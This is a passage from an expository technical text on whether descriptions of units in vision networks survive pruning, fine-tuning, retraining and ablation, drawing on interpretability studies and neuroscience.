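The weights of a trained network stay fixed until somebody changes them, whereas responses in the visual cortex can drift over weeks without any intervention. But people often retrain networks on new images, cut connections to make them smaller, or train new copies from scratch. Each of these changes the other units present or the strengths of the connections, so an old description of a unit may no longer be true.

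### Removing units upstream

In a feedforward network, removing a unit can affect only the later units that depend on it. Take a unit that adds up the inputs from two earlier channels, A and B, and suppose an experimenter tests it with bars at three tilts:

| Tilt from upright | Input from A | Input from B | Response with both | Response without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| 45° | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
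| 90° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The unit prefers a tilt of 45 degrees with both channels and upright bars without B. Fixing B at its average of −1 gives responses of 3, 2 and 0, so the unit again prefers upright bars. If B's input had been the same at every tilt, removing it would have raised or lowered the whole curve without changing the preferred tilt.

Few researchers have tested whether receptive fields in trained vision networks shift when other parts of the network change. Most ablation experiments, including those in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) and *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), measure how well the damaged network classifies images but do not remap the remaining units.

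Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) ran the closest test in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, removing connections instead of whole channels. These connections were kernels, small grids of weights that each link one lower channel to one higher channel. For a chosen channel, they estimated how much each upstream kernel contributed to its response, then set the least important kernels to zero without retraining the network. They correlated the channel's responses to 2,000 photographs before the cuts with its responses to the same photographs afterward.

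Many channels needed only a small part of the network. In an AlexNet whose training had pushed unneeded weights towards zero, all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 with their original responses after losing half their upstream kernels. As more kernels were removed, the channels differed increasingly in how well they kept those responses, and a few still kept them after losing 99.9 per cent. For one third-layer channel, 13 of its 12,864 upstream kernels were enough to produce very similar responses. Those 13 mainly detect a magenta dot to the right of centre, which is far simpler than what the channel's feature visualization had suggested.

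These figures are close to a best case, because Hamblin and colleagues chose the cuts to protect the channel and tested them on the same photographs they had used to choose them. A correlation also doesn't measure changes in the overall strength of the response.

A channel's description can change when kernels are removed in a way that protects only some of its responses. One fifth-layer channel responded to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders. When Hamblin and colleagues kept the kernels that mattered most for terriers, the response to cylinders broke down after fewer cuts than the response to terriers. The reverse happened when they protected the response to cylinders. The two sets of kernels overlapped in the first layer and diverged in later layers. As a control, they mixed the terrier and cylinder images, split them at random into two halves and repeated the procedure for each half.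 The two resulting sets of kernels were nearly the same.

They also remapped a fourth-layer channel that detects concentric circles, using quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and angles. The intact channel responded to arcs at a wide range of angles. After they pruned it to preserve the response to one arc, it still responded to arcs of other sizes at that angle but had lost its sensitivity to other angles. Someone who mapped only the pruned channel would probably call it a curve detector. Removing upstream connections can therefore make an accurate description wrong, but the channels were hand-picked, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary damage would do the same.

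### Labelling channels by overlap

To follow many channels through a change, researchers need to describe them automatically and consistently. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced a method for this in *Network Dissection*, which compares where a channel is active with regions that people have labelled. They assembled images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes. Most of the images are labelled pixel by pixel.

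For each channel, the method finds the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across all the images. It enlarges the channel's activation map to the size of the image and marks every pixel above that level. It then compares the marked area M with the area L that carries a given label:

overlap = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M or L or both)

Suppose M covers 100,000 pixels over the whole dataset, the label "lamp" covers 200,000, and they share 20,000. The overlap is 20,000 / 280,000, or about 0.07. Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they assign the channel the one with the highest overlap.

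An overlap of 0.04 is a low threshold. If M and L are the same size, only about 8 per cent of the channel's active area needs to fall on the concept. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors in every network but not the ranking of the networks. People who looked at the most active image regions accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels in AlexNet's fifth layer and 37 per cent in its first. They accepted 91 per cent of the descriptions written by other people for the fifth layer and 82 per cent for the first.

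The method sets the activation level relative to each channel's own range, so a channel that responds half as strongly everywhere keeps its label. It labels each channel with only the best-scoring concept, so a tiny change can replace one label with another if their scores are close.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues first used the method to test whether single channels deserve labels at all. Perhaps any mixture of channels would match a concept equally well. They took the 256 channels in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and replaced them with 256 mixtures,

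r = Q f(x)

where f(x) is the list of original activations and Q is a random rotation. A rotation loses no information, so the later layers can undo it and the network's outputs stay exactly the same.

A two-channel example shows what rotation does to the labels. Suppose a lamp produces the activations (1, 0) and a bed produces (0, 1). After a rotation by 45 degrees, the lamp produces (0.71, −0.71) and the bed produces (0.71, 0.71). The first new channel responds equally to both objects, although the two channels together still distinguish them perfectly.

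In AlexNet, rotating the layer reduced the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations had smaller effects. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also retrained the later layers on top of a rotated and an unrotated layer. The two networks reached almost the same accuracy, 51.7 and 51.9 per cent. Training therefore tends to line up concepts with single channels, but two networks can behave identically and still need quite different descriptions of their channels.

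The result concerns random mixtures, whereas Klindt and colleagues chose directions by clustering and found them easier to interpret than single units. They could find such directions even among the half of a layer's units that were hardest to interpret. They mention a common explanation for why single units are meaningful, which is that rectification acts on each unit separately and so sets the units apart from other directions in the layer.

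### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing network further, usually on new images for a new task. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's object categories and fine-tuned it to recognise scenes, then did the reverse with a network trained on scenes. They compared the concept labels of the 256 channels in the fifth layer before and after fine-tuning. The label stayed the same for 139 channels (54 per cent) when the network went from objects to scenes, and for 135 (53 per cent) in the other direction.

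One channel changed from white dogs to waterfalls, and two others from dogs to horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. Several channels in the network that moved to objects became dog detectors, as ImageNet has many categories of dog. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 channels that changed on the way from objects to scenes by what the old and new concepts had in common:

| What the two concepts shared | Channels |
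|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

This suggests that fine-tuning usually adjusts what a channel responds to instead of replacing it with something unrelated. Fine-tuning can therefore make a specific description false more easily than a general one. "White dog" was no longer true of the channel that went from dogs to waterfalls, but "white, with a shaggy texture" might have been.

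Some of the changes could also come from the labelling. The waterfall channel was labelled "white" and "crystalline" before its label settled, and a channel whose two best concepts have almost the same score could switch labels with hardly any change in its responses. A fair estimate of the effect of new images would require a comparison with a network that continued training on the old ones, because labels also change during ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues followed two channels that first detected roads and later detected cars and aeroplanes.

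### Pruning and retraining

Engineers often prune a network by setting many of its weights to zero, then retrain the remaining weights to recover accuracy. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested how this affects the labels in a ResNet-50. They removed 20 per cent of the weights, chosen by magnitude, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. They repeated this cycle, which kept all the channels but left fewer connections between them each time.

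The pruned network was as accurate as the original and had about as many labelled channels (the threshold for a label was an overlap of 0.05) until fewer than 16.8 per cent of the weights were left. With further pruning, accuracy and the number of labels declined together, and labels for objects and scenes were the most likely to disappear.

The total could stay stable even if many channels' labels changed, so Frankle and Bau also followed individual channels. With 89 per cent of the weights removed, nearly 80 per cent of the originally labelled channels still had a label, and about 70 per cent of those had the same one. Together, these figures imply that about 56 per cent of the originally labelled channels kept their label. This is close to the figure for fine-tuning, but the studies used different networks and thresholds, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

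The experiment combined two changes, removing connections and then retraining the network almost from the start. Perhaps surprisingly, many labels survived, probably partly because every pruned network restarted from the same early weights. Frankle and Bau warned that removing whole channels, or retraining more gently, could give different results.

Pruning can also make a channel match a concept without any retraining. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) describes pruning a network and resetting the surviving weights to their random starting values. Some units already matched simple concepts such as colours. The choice of which weights to remove had evidently preserved part of what the network had learned.

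### Networks trained from different starting weights

If researchers retrain the same design from new random weights, there is no reason for channel 17 to do what it did before. The order of channels within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change the network's output. Bau and colleagues trained three more copies of their scene network this way and found similar numbers of detectors in each. To learn whether individual channels recur, researchers have to search the retrained network for matches.

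Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks based on AlexNet from different starting weights. The networks' accuracies on ImageNet were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. For each channel in one network, the researchers looked for the channel in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most closely with its own across all images and positions.

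Correlations ranged from near 1 for the best pairs to near 0.3 for the worst, so many channels had an almost perfect counterpart but others did not. On average, matches were closest in the first layer and poorest in the fourth. When Li and colleagues used mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer were the same.

They then required each channel to have its own partner, which made many of the poorer matches much worse. They suggested that one network might use six channels to represent faces and another five, leaving one of the six with an almost unrelated partner. Both networks would then represent the same things but divide them up differently, so a description of a single channel would not carry over, though a description of the group might.

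*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended the search to eight networks of different designs. Five analyse images and were trained with category labels, with captions or without labels. The other three generate images. The researchers ran 1,600 generated images through the networks and correlated the activation maps of all their channels and units. They kept a pair only if each member was among the other's five closest matches, then grouped duplicates.

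A set of images typically yielded about 50 shared concepts. They included heads, hands and shirts, but also outlines, shading and skin tone, which a list of object names would omit. This is strong evidence that some descriptions depend more on the visual world than on any one network. But 50 is few compared with the thousands of channels in these networks.

Larger networks have more shared units, though not in proportion to their size. In Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, a unit counts as shared if it and a unit in another network are each other's single best match. The vision networks had between 80 million and 5 billion parameters, and the researchers compared them on 50,000 images made by generative models. The number of shared units R grew with the total number of units x as

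R = c xᵅ

where c is a constant and the exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many units would therefore have three to five times as many shared ones, and their share of the total would fall by half or more.

Two units can be each other's best match without being very similar, so the number of matches alone does not prove that matched units do the same thing. However, untrained networks had very few matches, and the number did not grow consistently with network size. The shared units also became more selective as networks grew, while the rest remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues proposed that the most useful features in a network have their own units and the others are in superposition, in combinations that differ from one network to the next. If so, the units that are easiest to describe are also the most likely to have descriptions that hold in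 another network, but most units in a large network are not of this kind.

### Following features through adaptation

Researchers have begun to ask the same questions about sparse autoencoder features. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features on one layer of CLIP. They compared CLIP with eleven versions of it, each adapted to a different classification task. The adaptation added a few learned tokens to CLIP's input and early layers and left its weights unchanged.

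For each class of image, they found the features that were active in the most patches before and after adaptation. The table gives the average number of features per class for three of the tasks, along with the accuracy on the classes used for adaptation:

| Task | Highly active before and after | Only before | Only after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56% | 88% |
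| Textures | 8.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 53% | 75% |
| Satellite images | 6.9 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 43% | 73% |

For flowers, accuracy rose by more than 30 points while the set of active features barely changed. Lim and colleagues concluded that adaptation mostly connects existing features to the right classes. Satellite images, which look least like ordinary photographs, were the main exception.

Two limits of the study weaken this evidence of stability. The weights were frozen, so the network could change less than in full fine-tuning, which the study did not test. The autoencoder had also learned its features from the original CLIP. If adaptation had created a new direction in the layer, the autoencoder would have had no feature for it and might have represented it as a mixture of old ones.

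Newer methods try to avoid this problem by learning from both versions of a network at once. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that receives the activity of the original and the fine-tuned network joined into one list:

z = max(0, W [a₁, a₂] + b)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two networks for the same input, and z is a single list of features that must reconstruct both. If a feature helps reconstruct only a₂, fine-tuning may have added it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this design with one that receives only the difference a₂ − a₁ and so doesn't have to represent whatever stayed the same. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), ordinary crosscoders are not sensitive enough to find the subtle changes that fine-tuning on a narrow task produces. Researchers have developed these methods mainly on language models, so the older counts of channel labels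 are still more direct evidence about full fine-tuning in vision networks.

### When the method fails and the unit has not changed

A unit may still behave as before even if its description changes after the network is altered. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations show almost anything while the network still processes ordinary images nearly as before. In one altered network, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In another, accuracy did not change, although the visualizations of all 512 channels in a layer became almost identical.

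Deliberate tampering is probably rare, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unaltered InceptionV1. They used units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known category. If the visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured how similar the activations were in every layer, on a scale where two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0.

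For about the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0. In those layers, a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. Synthetic images have unusual colours and textures, so some difference is expected in the earliest layers. The difference is harder to explain this way in the middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The check covers only last-layer units, so visualizations of units in earlier layers might score higher.

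Geirhos and colleagues then asked what a visualization could guarantee in principle. Suppose a researcher knows the images that give a unit its highest and lowest responses, and the values of those responses. Without further knowledge, the safest prediction for any other image is halfway between the two values, and the error can be as large as

(highest response − lowest response) / 2

They proved that no better way of reading the visualization can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for every unit there is another possible unit with the same two extreme images and very different responses in between. There is not even a guaranteed way to tell whether the response to a new image is closer to the top or the bottom of the unit's range. Assuming the response is a convex function of the image does not help. A guarantee becomes possible under much stronger assumptions,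 such as knowing that the response changes only slowly as the image changes.

These proofs mean that two units with the same visualization may behave differently, and that a researcher needs other evidence to rule this out. They concern the worst case, though, and do not show that visualizations of real units are useless. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people used visualizations to predict units' responses well above chance.

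The opposite failure also occurs. Morcos and Leavitt describe a test of saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly matter most to a network's decision. Many of these maps looked nearly the same after the testers had replaced all the network's weights with random ones. Some closely resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which knows nothing about the network. There are thus four possible outcomes when a researcher changes a network and describes it again:

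| | Description stays the same | Description changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Responses stay the same** | The old description still holds | The altered visualizations |
| **Responses change** | The saliency maps after randomising | The channel that went from dogs to waterfalls |

A researcher can tell these cases apart by running the same photographs through both versions of the network and comparing the unit's responses, as Hamblin and colleagues did after pruning. This doesn't rely on a label or visualization, which could mislead. It also shows whether the unit now responds more weakly to everything or responds most strongly to different images, which a label from Network Dissection can't always reveal. But the comparison only covers the photographs used, so it will miss a change in a channel's response to waterfalls if none of them shows a waterfall.

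## From what a unit responds to, to what it does

An accurate, stable description of what drives a unit is not enough to determine what the unit does. In an image classifier, a unit affects the output only through its connections to later units, and those connections have their own weights. Two units that respond identically to every image can therefore have opposite effects on the output.

Suppose units A and B both respond to snow, with an activation of 2 if the picture contains snow and 0 if it doesn't. The network computes its score for the category "ski resort" as

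score = 1 + 1.5a − 0.5b

where a and b are the two activations. For a snowy picture, removing the units has these effects:

| Units left in the network | Score for "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 3 |
| B only | 0 |
| A only | 4 |

Unit A raises the category's score and unit B lowers it, but bars, top photographs and feature visualizations would give the same results for both. A third snow unit with all-zero outgoing weights would also have the same response map, but removing it would not change the network's output.

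Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, call a unit's effect on the output its projective field, a term they credit to a 1988 paper by Lehky and Sejnowski. They combine the receptive and projective fields into a single number, the unit's contribution. The simplest version multiplies the unit's activation h by the rate at which the output y changes with it:

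contribution = h × ∂y/∂h

In the example, A contributes 3 and B contributes −1. Contributions can be negative, unlike rectified activations, so a very active unit may be lowering the output.

Melander and colleagues measured contributions in a ResNet-50 for 50,000 photographs and looked for groups of channels that contributed together. Removing about 2 per cent of the channels, chosen this way for the category "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy for that spider and hardly affected other categories. When they chose channels by activation instead, they had to remove more to eliminate recognition of a category.

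### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Researchers often assume that a unit with a clear preference is important to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this for class selectivity, which measures how strongly a unit prefers one category of image:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the unit's average activation for the category that drives it most, and m₂ is its average for all other categories. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all categories and 1 if it responds to only one.

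They used a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set one unit or channel at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In the digit network, selectivity had almost no correlation with the drop in performance (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to reduce performance less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

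The negative correlation probably arises because early channels detect things such as edges, which occur in every category. Removing an edge detector can damage recognition generally, even though its class selectivity is close to zero. Even a curve detector whose function is very easy to describe would have low class selectivity, because wheels, cups and many other objects contain curves. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading, but acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features.

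The size of the damage also depends on how the researcher removes a unit. In the CIFAR-10 network, fixing channels at their average activation did more harm than setting them to zero.

### Damage to particular categories

Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy misses most of what a unit does. They removed single channels from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing one channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall category by 50 points.

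The difference arises because overall accuracy is an average across categories, so a loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common categories lowers it by only about 0.06 points. For more than half the channels in the fifth layer, removing that channel alone reduced accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points.

The largest of 365 drops will tend to be large even if the changes are random. Zhou and colleagues therefore rotated the layer, as in the earlier test of concept labels, and removed random mixtures of channels. The largest drops were smaller for these mixtures than for real channels, so chance does not account for the whole effect. When they removed the five channels that mattered most for a category, its accuracy fell by about 28 points on average, and when they removed ten, it fell by more than 40. Removing random channels made almost no difference.

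A channel's class selectivity predicted its largest drop in accuracy for any one category better than it predicted the channel's effect on overall accuracy. However, Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, described the correlation with the largest drop as relatively weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for recognising a category, but many were unimportant. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that a selective unit helps the network recognise its category, but researchers have to test whether it does.

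A small effect from removing a unit doesn't prove that the network makes no use of it, either. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that several units sometimes represent the same feature. If two channels both detect beds and either is enough to recognise a bedroom, removing one will do little harm, but removing both will do a lot.

### Training with more or less selectivity

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit that was present throughout training. It cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

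classification loss − α × average selectivity

Training reduces class selectivity when α is negative and increases it when α is positive. The α term does not apply to the final layer, whose units have to be selective because each stands for a category.

A ResNet18 trained in the ordinary way on a smaller version of ImageNet had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 per cent. Lowering selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6 per cent, and even at 0.12, accuracy was no different from that of the ordinary network. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity about twentyfold lowered accuracy by about 2 points. In the ResNet18, even the smallest increase in selectivity tested lowered accuracy significantly, and the largest brought it down to about 25 per cent.

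Leavitt and Morcos checked whether training had just moved the selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. They searched for the most selective mixtures and found that these had become less selective too.

The experiment shows that a network can classify images well with little class selectivity in its units, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. The bed channel can matter for recognising bedrooms in one trained network even if a differently trained network recognises them without one.

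### Removing objects and drawing them

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, connected descriptions of units more directly to the units' effects. They ranked the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 by how much removing each one impaired recognition of a given type of scene. For ski resorts, the top four were labeled snow, mountains, houses and trees. The ranking did not use the labels, so their good fit to ski resorts is evidence that they contain some information about function.

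The researchers ranked the channels on training images and tested the effects on new ones. The test was to tell ski resorts from all other scenes, with 50 per cent expected by chance:

| Channels removed | Accuracy for ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 units lowered overall accuracy on the 365 scene types from only 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. Keeping only those 20 nearly preserved recognition of ski resorts but ruined recognition of most other scenes. The pattern was similar across all scene types.

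Bau and colleagues also studied a generative adversarial network, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, here of a church. Its units become active before the image exists, so a label such as "tree" describes what appears in the output, not what the unit responds to. Switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3 per cent of the tree pixels across 10,000 images, and the network generated plausible walls and windows where the trees had been. Other units must also help to generate trees, since nearly half the tree pixels remained.

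The effect of switching units on can depend on the rest of the image, just as their responses can. The researchers set 20 door units to a high activation at one place in the image. On a building, this usually produced a door of a suitable size and style, most easily where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree, the same activation almost never produced a door.

### Tuning and lesions in a microprocessor

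Researchers cannot easily check whether tuning curves and lesions lead to a correct account of a brain, because nobody has a correct account to compare the results with. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used both methods on a system that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 processor in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors starting up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

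To imitate lesions, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but none has the function of running that game, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Transistors form parts of simple circuits, such as ones that add two binary digits, and a game may need a circuit that the other two don't use while starting up.

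For the tuning curves, Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single peak like that of many cortical cells. They knew from the processor's design that the five examples they showed had no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. They thought the tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

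The measurements were accurate in both cases, but the error was in inferring function from them. Starting a game uses many parts of the processor at once, so a lesion can't show which operation a transistor performs. Jonas and Kording suggested that lesions would be more informative if the processor repeated a single mathematical operation. The ski resort experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because it compared effects across hundreds of categories, whereas a game either starts or doesn't. Even so, a channel's being necessary for recognising ski resorts does not show what calculation it takes part in.

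### Effects through later attention layers

In a vision transformer, a unit adds its output to one token, and later attention layers can carry that information to other tokens. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced this route in CLIP, which takes its representation of an image from an extra class token. Units' direct effect on this token is almost the same for every image, so it explains little about what each unit does.

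They calculated how much of a unit's output reaches the final description through the later attention heads. For one head, the effect is

(p₀a₀ + p₁a₁ + … + pₙaₙ) × d

where pᵢ is the unit's activation at token i, aᵢ is the attention that the extra token pays to token i, and d is a direction in CLIP's output. The direction depends only on the weights. Adding up the results for all later heads gives what Gandelsman and colleagues call the second-order effect.

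The formula explains how a unit can respond equally strongly in two images but affect one output much more than the other. Suppose its activation is 2 at a single patch in each image. If the extra token gives that patch an attention weight of 0.3 in one image and 0.01 in the other, the multipliers for d are 0.6 and 0.02.

For each unit, the effect was large enough to matter in fewer than 2 per cent of images. The units with the largest effects were in the late layers, just before the attention layers that contribute most to the output. The researchers then removed the effects of all the units in layer 9 of a 12-layer CLIP model in two ways. Accuracy on ImageNet was 52.3 per cent when they fixed the units at their average activations and let the later layers run, but 29.6 per cent when they replaced only the second-order effects in the final output with their averages.

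They explained the gap by self-repair, in which other parts of a network make up for a missing unit. Suppose a unit normally adds 3 to a score, and removing it causes a later unit to add 2 more than before. Ablation then lowers the score by only 1, although the unit was contributing 3. Both numbers are correct, because ablation measures how much the network depends on the unit, while the second-order effect measures what the unit supplies in the intact network.

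CLIP represents images and text in the same output space, so the researchers could describe in words the direction in which each unit pushed the output. Many units pushed it towards several unrelated things, such as one that pushed it towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a type of car. To test the descriptions, the researchers used these overlaps to generate pictures that CLIP might misclassify. On average, 22.7 out of 100 pictures of dogs fooled CLIP into choosing "deer", compared with 0.3 when they used random units. For four other pairs of categories, the average was between 5 and 8. Most of the pictures did not fool CLIP, but the descriptions predicted its mistakes far better than chance.

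The calculation treats the attention weights as fixed, so it misses units that act by changing where later layers attend. The register neurons described earlier are probably among them, because they create tokens that attract attention.

### Steering with units and features

Steering means setting a unit or feature to a chosen value while the network runs. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) raised features in a late layer of CLIP to a very high activation at every patch and measured how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. Of 12,000 features, 1,322 (11 per cent) shifted the output mainly towards one or a few concepts. About 100, including one for dragons, shifted nearly all the probability to a single word. Other features had little or no effect, or spread probability over hundreds of words.

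The researchers also steered single entries of the tokens, which they treated as the layer's units. They sampled a quarter of the features and a quarter of the units, and found that the features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words and the units to about 50. Much of this difference arose because there were 64 times as many features as units, and similar proportions of both were steerable.

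Steering a feature to an extreme value shows what it can do, but it may do something different at ordinary activations. Suppressing features that are already active is closer to a test of normal function. Joseph and colleagues looked for features that were more active when someone had added misleading words to a picture, such as "tiger" written across another object. They found 495 among 49,152 and set them to zero. Accuracy on three sets of such pictures rose from 66 to 72 per cent, from 63 to 67 and from 54 to 79, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points. Because they had chosen the features by their responses, the result suggests that responses predicted function here, at least for the group as a whole.

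Single features can have much weaker effects. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* reports tests of eight features in an aircraft classifier. Suppressing one throughout the image lowered the score of the correct aircraft by 0.098 on average. If the other scores stay the same, this reduces the odds of the correct answer against any other by about 9 per cent. Suppressing random features had almost no effect, and even suppressing the selected ones changed no predictions. Blurring parts of the image had a much larger effect, but it also removes information carried by many other features. The selected features seem to mark regions that matter to the classifier, though none seems decisive on its own.

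An autoencoder that reconstructs the layer poorly is also a poor tool for intervention. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) introduced a method that strengthens the features already active in an image to improve CLIP's classifications. This steering can make the classifications worse when reconstruction is poor, so one version of the method switches it off in those cases.

Two features may also respond to similar things without having the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) sets out a test for this using two separately trained autoencoders. The researchers remove a feature from the first and its closest match from the second, then compare the changes d₁ and d₂ in the image network's output:

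error = ‖d₂ − d₁‖² / ‖d₁‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which is the error when the second change has the same direction as the first but half the size. A pair can fail because the second autoencoder has split the first feature into several, none of which could reproduce the effect alone.

### What to add to a response map

A claim about what a unit does needs a prediction about the network's output. Morcos and Leavitt show how to make such a prediction precise, using feature-selective units such as curve detectors. Finding units that respond to curves shows only that they exist. A stronger hypothesis is that removing them will lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, and that removing units with a stronger preference for curves will lower it more.

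To test a hypothesis about what units do, a researcher has to intervene on them and measure accuracy on the categories the hypothesis names, using images that were not used to choose the units. The researcher should also remove other units with similar activity for comparison, because any damage may lower accuracy. If removing one curve detector has little effect, the researcher should remove several together before concluding that the network does not use them.

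The intervention should also use activations that occur in practice, because setting a unit to zero may put later layers in a state they never normally reach. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes activation patching as an alternative, in which a researcher saves a unit's activation for one image and inserts it while the network processes another. For example, inserting a curve detector's response to a wheel while the network processes a square window would test whether the detector can push the output towards round objects at an activation it reaches in practice.

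Morcos and Leavitt recommend comparing single units with directions that combine several of them. If removing a direction that represents curves harms recognition of round objects more than removing any single curve detector does, the network relies more on the combination than on any one unit, however clear its response map.

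## Does the lesson from neuroscience apply to networks?

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how much single cells can explain, and the experiments on V1 have given critics of single-cell maps an argument that seems to carry over to networks:

1. A cortical cell's receptive field depends on activity across the visual system.
2. A description measured under one set of conditions need not hold under others.
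3. Units in vision networks depend on the rest of the image and network in the same way.
4. So researchers cannot trust maps of single units as accounts of what the units represent.

Chirimuuta and Gold argue for the claims about V1. Morcos and Leavitt are nearly as sceptical about single units in networks, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the brain.

### Barlow's neuron doctrine

In 1972 the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow defended the study of single cells in "Single Units and Sensation". He called his position a neuron doctrine, after an older theory that the brain consists of separate cells rather than one continuous structure. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* lists its five "dogmas". One is that to understand the nervous system, researchers should study interactions between cells, and not anything larger or smaller. Barlow also held that perception corresponds to the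 activity of a few high-level cells, each standing for something about as complex as the things words name. In his view, when such a cell fires fast, its "trigger feature", the pattern it responds to, is highly certain to be present.

Variable receptive fields are consistent with part of Barlow's view. He thought a "complete enough description" had to include how a cell responds to influences from other cells. Suppression by stripes in the surround is one such influence, so a map made with small spots on a blank screen is incomplete by his standard.

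The link between firing rate and certainty is harder to defend. In the earlier example of Heeger's formula, a cell fired 40 times per second in response to a grating at its preferred orientation, and 22 times per second when a mask was added. Without the mask, tilting the grating far enough to cut the cell's drive from 10 to about 7.5 would also lower the rate to 22, so you can't tell from the rate alone whether the grating was masked or tilted. A defender of Barlow could reply that a mask makes a grating harder to see, so certainty should be lower, but that doesn't explain the mice whose responses to gratings more than doubled when they ran.

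David Marr, an influential theorist of computer vision, had a different objection. He agreed with Barlow that nothing else in the brain observes what the cells do, but he thought that a description of the cells also needs a theory of the problem they solve. This objection would apply even if every receptive field were fixed.

Chirimuuta and Gold describe the neuron doctrine as a methodological assumption with some evidence behind it, and do not think the V1 results refute it. A physiologist could keep the doctrine by describing how each cell's receptive field varies, but would have to give it up if they explained the variation by circuits of many cells.

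### Modulated by the rest of the brain, or determined by it

The rest of the brain can affect a cell's receptive field in two ways. It can modulate the field, changing how strongly the cell responds but not which stimulus it prefers, or it can determine the field by setting that preference. Much of a receptive field map still holds under modulation, but the map can be wrong if the rest of the brain determines what the cell prefers.

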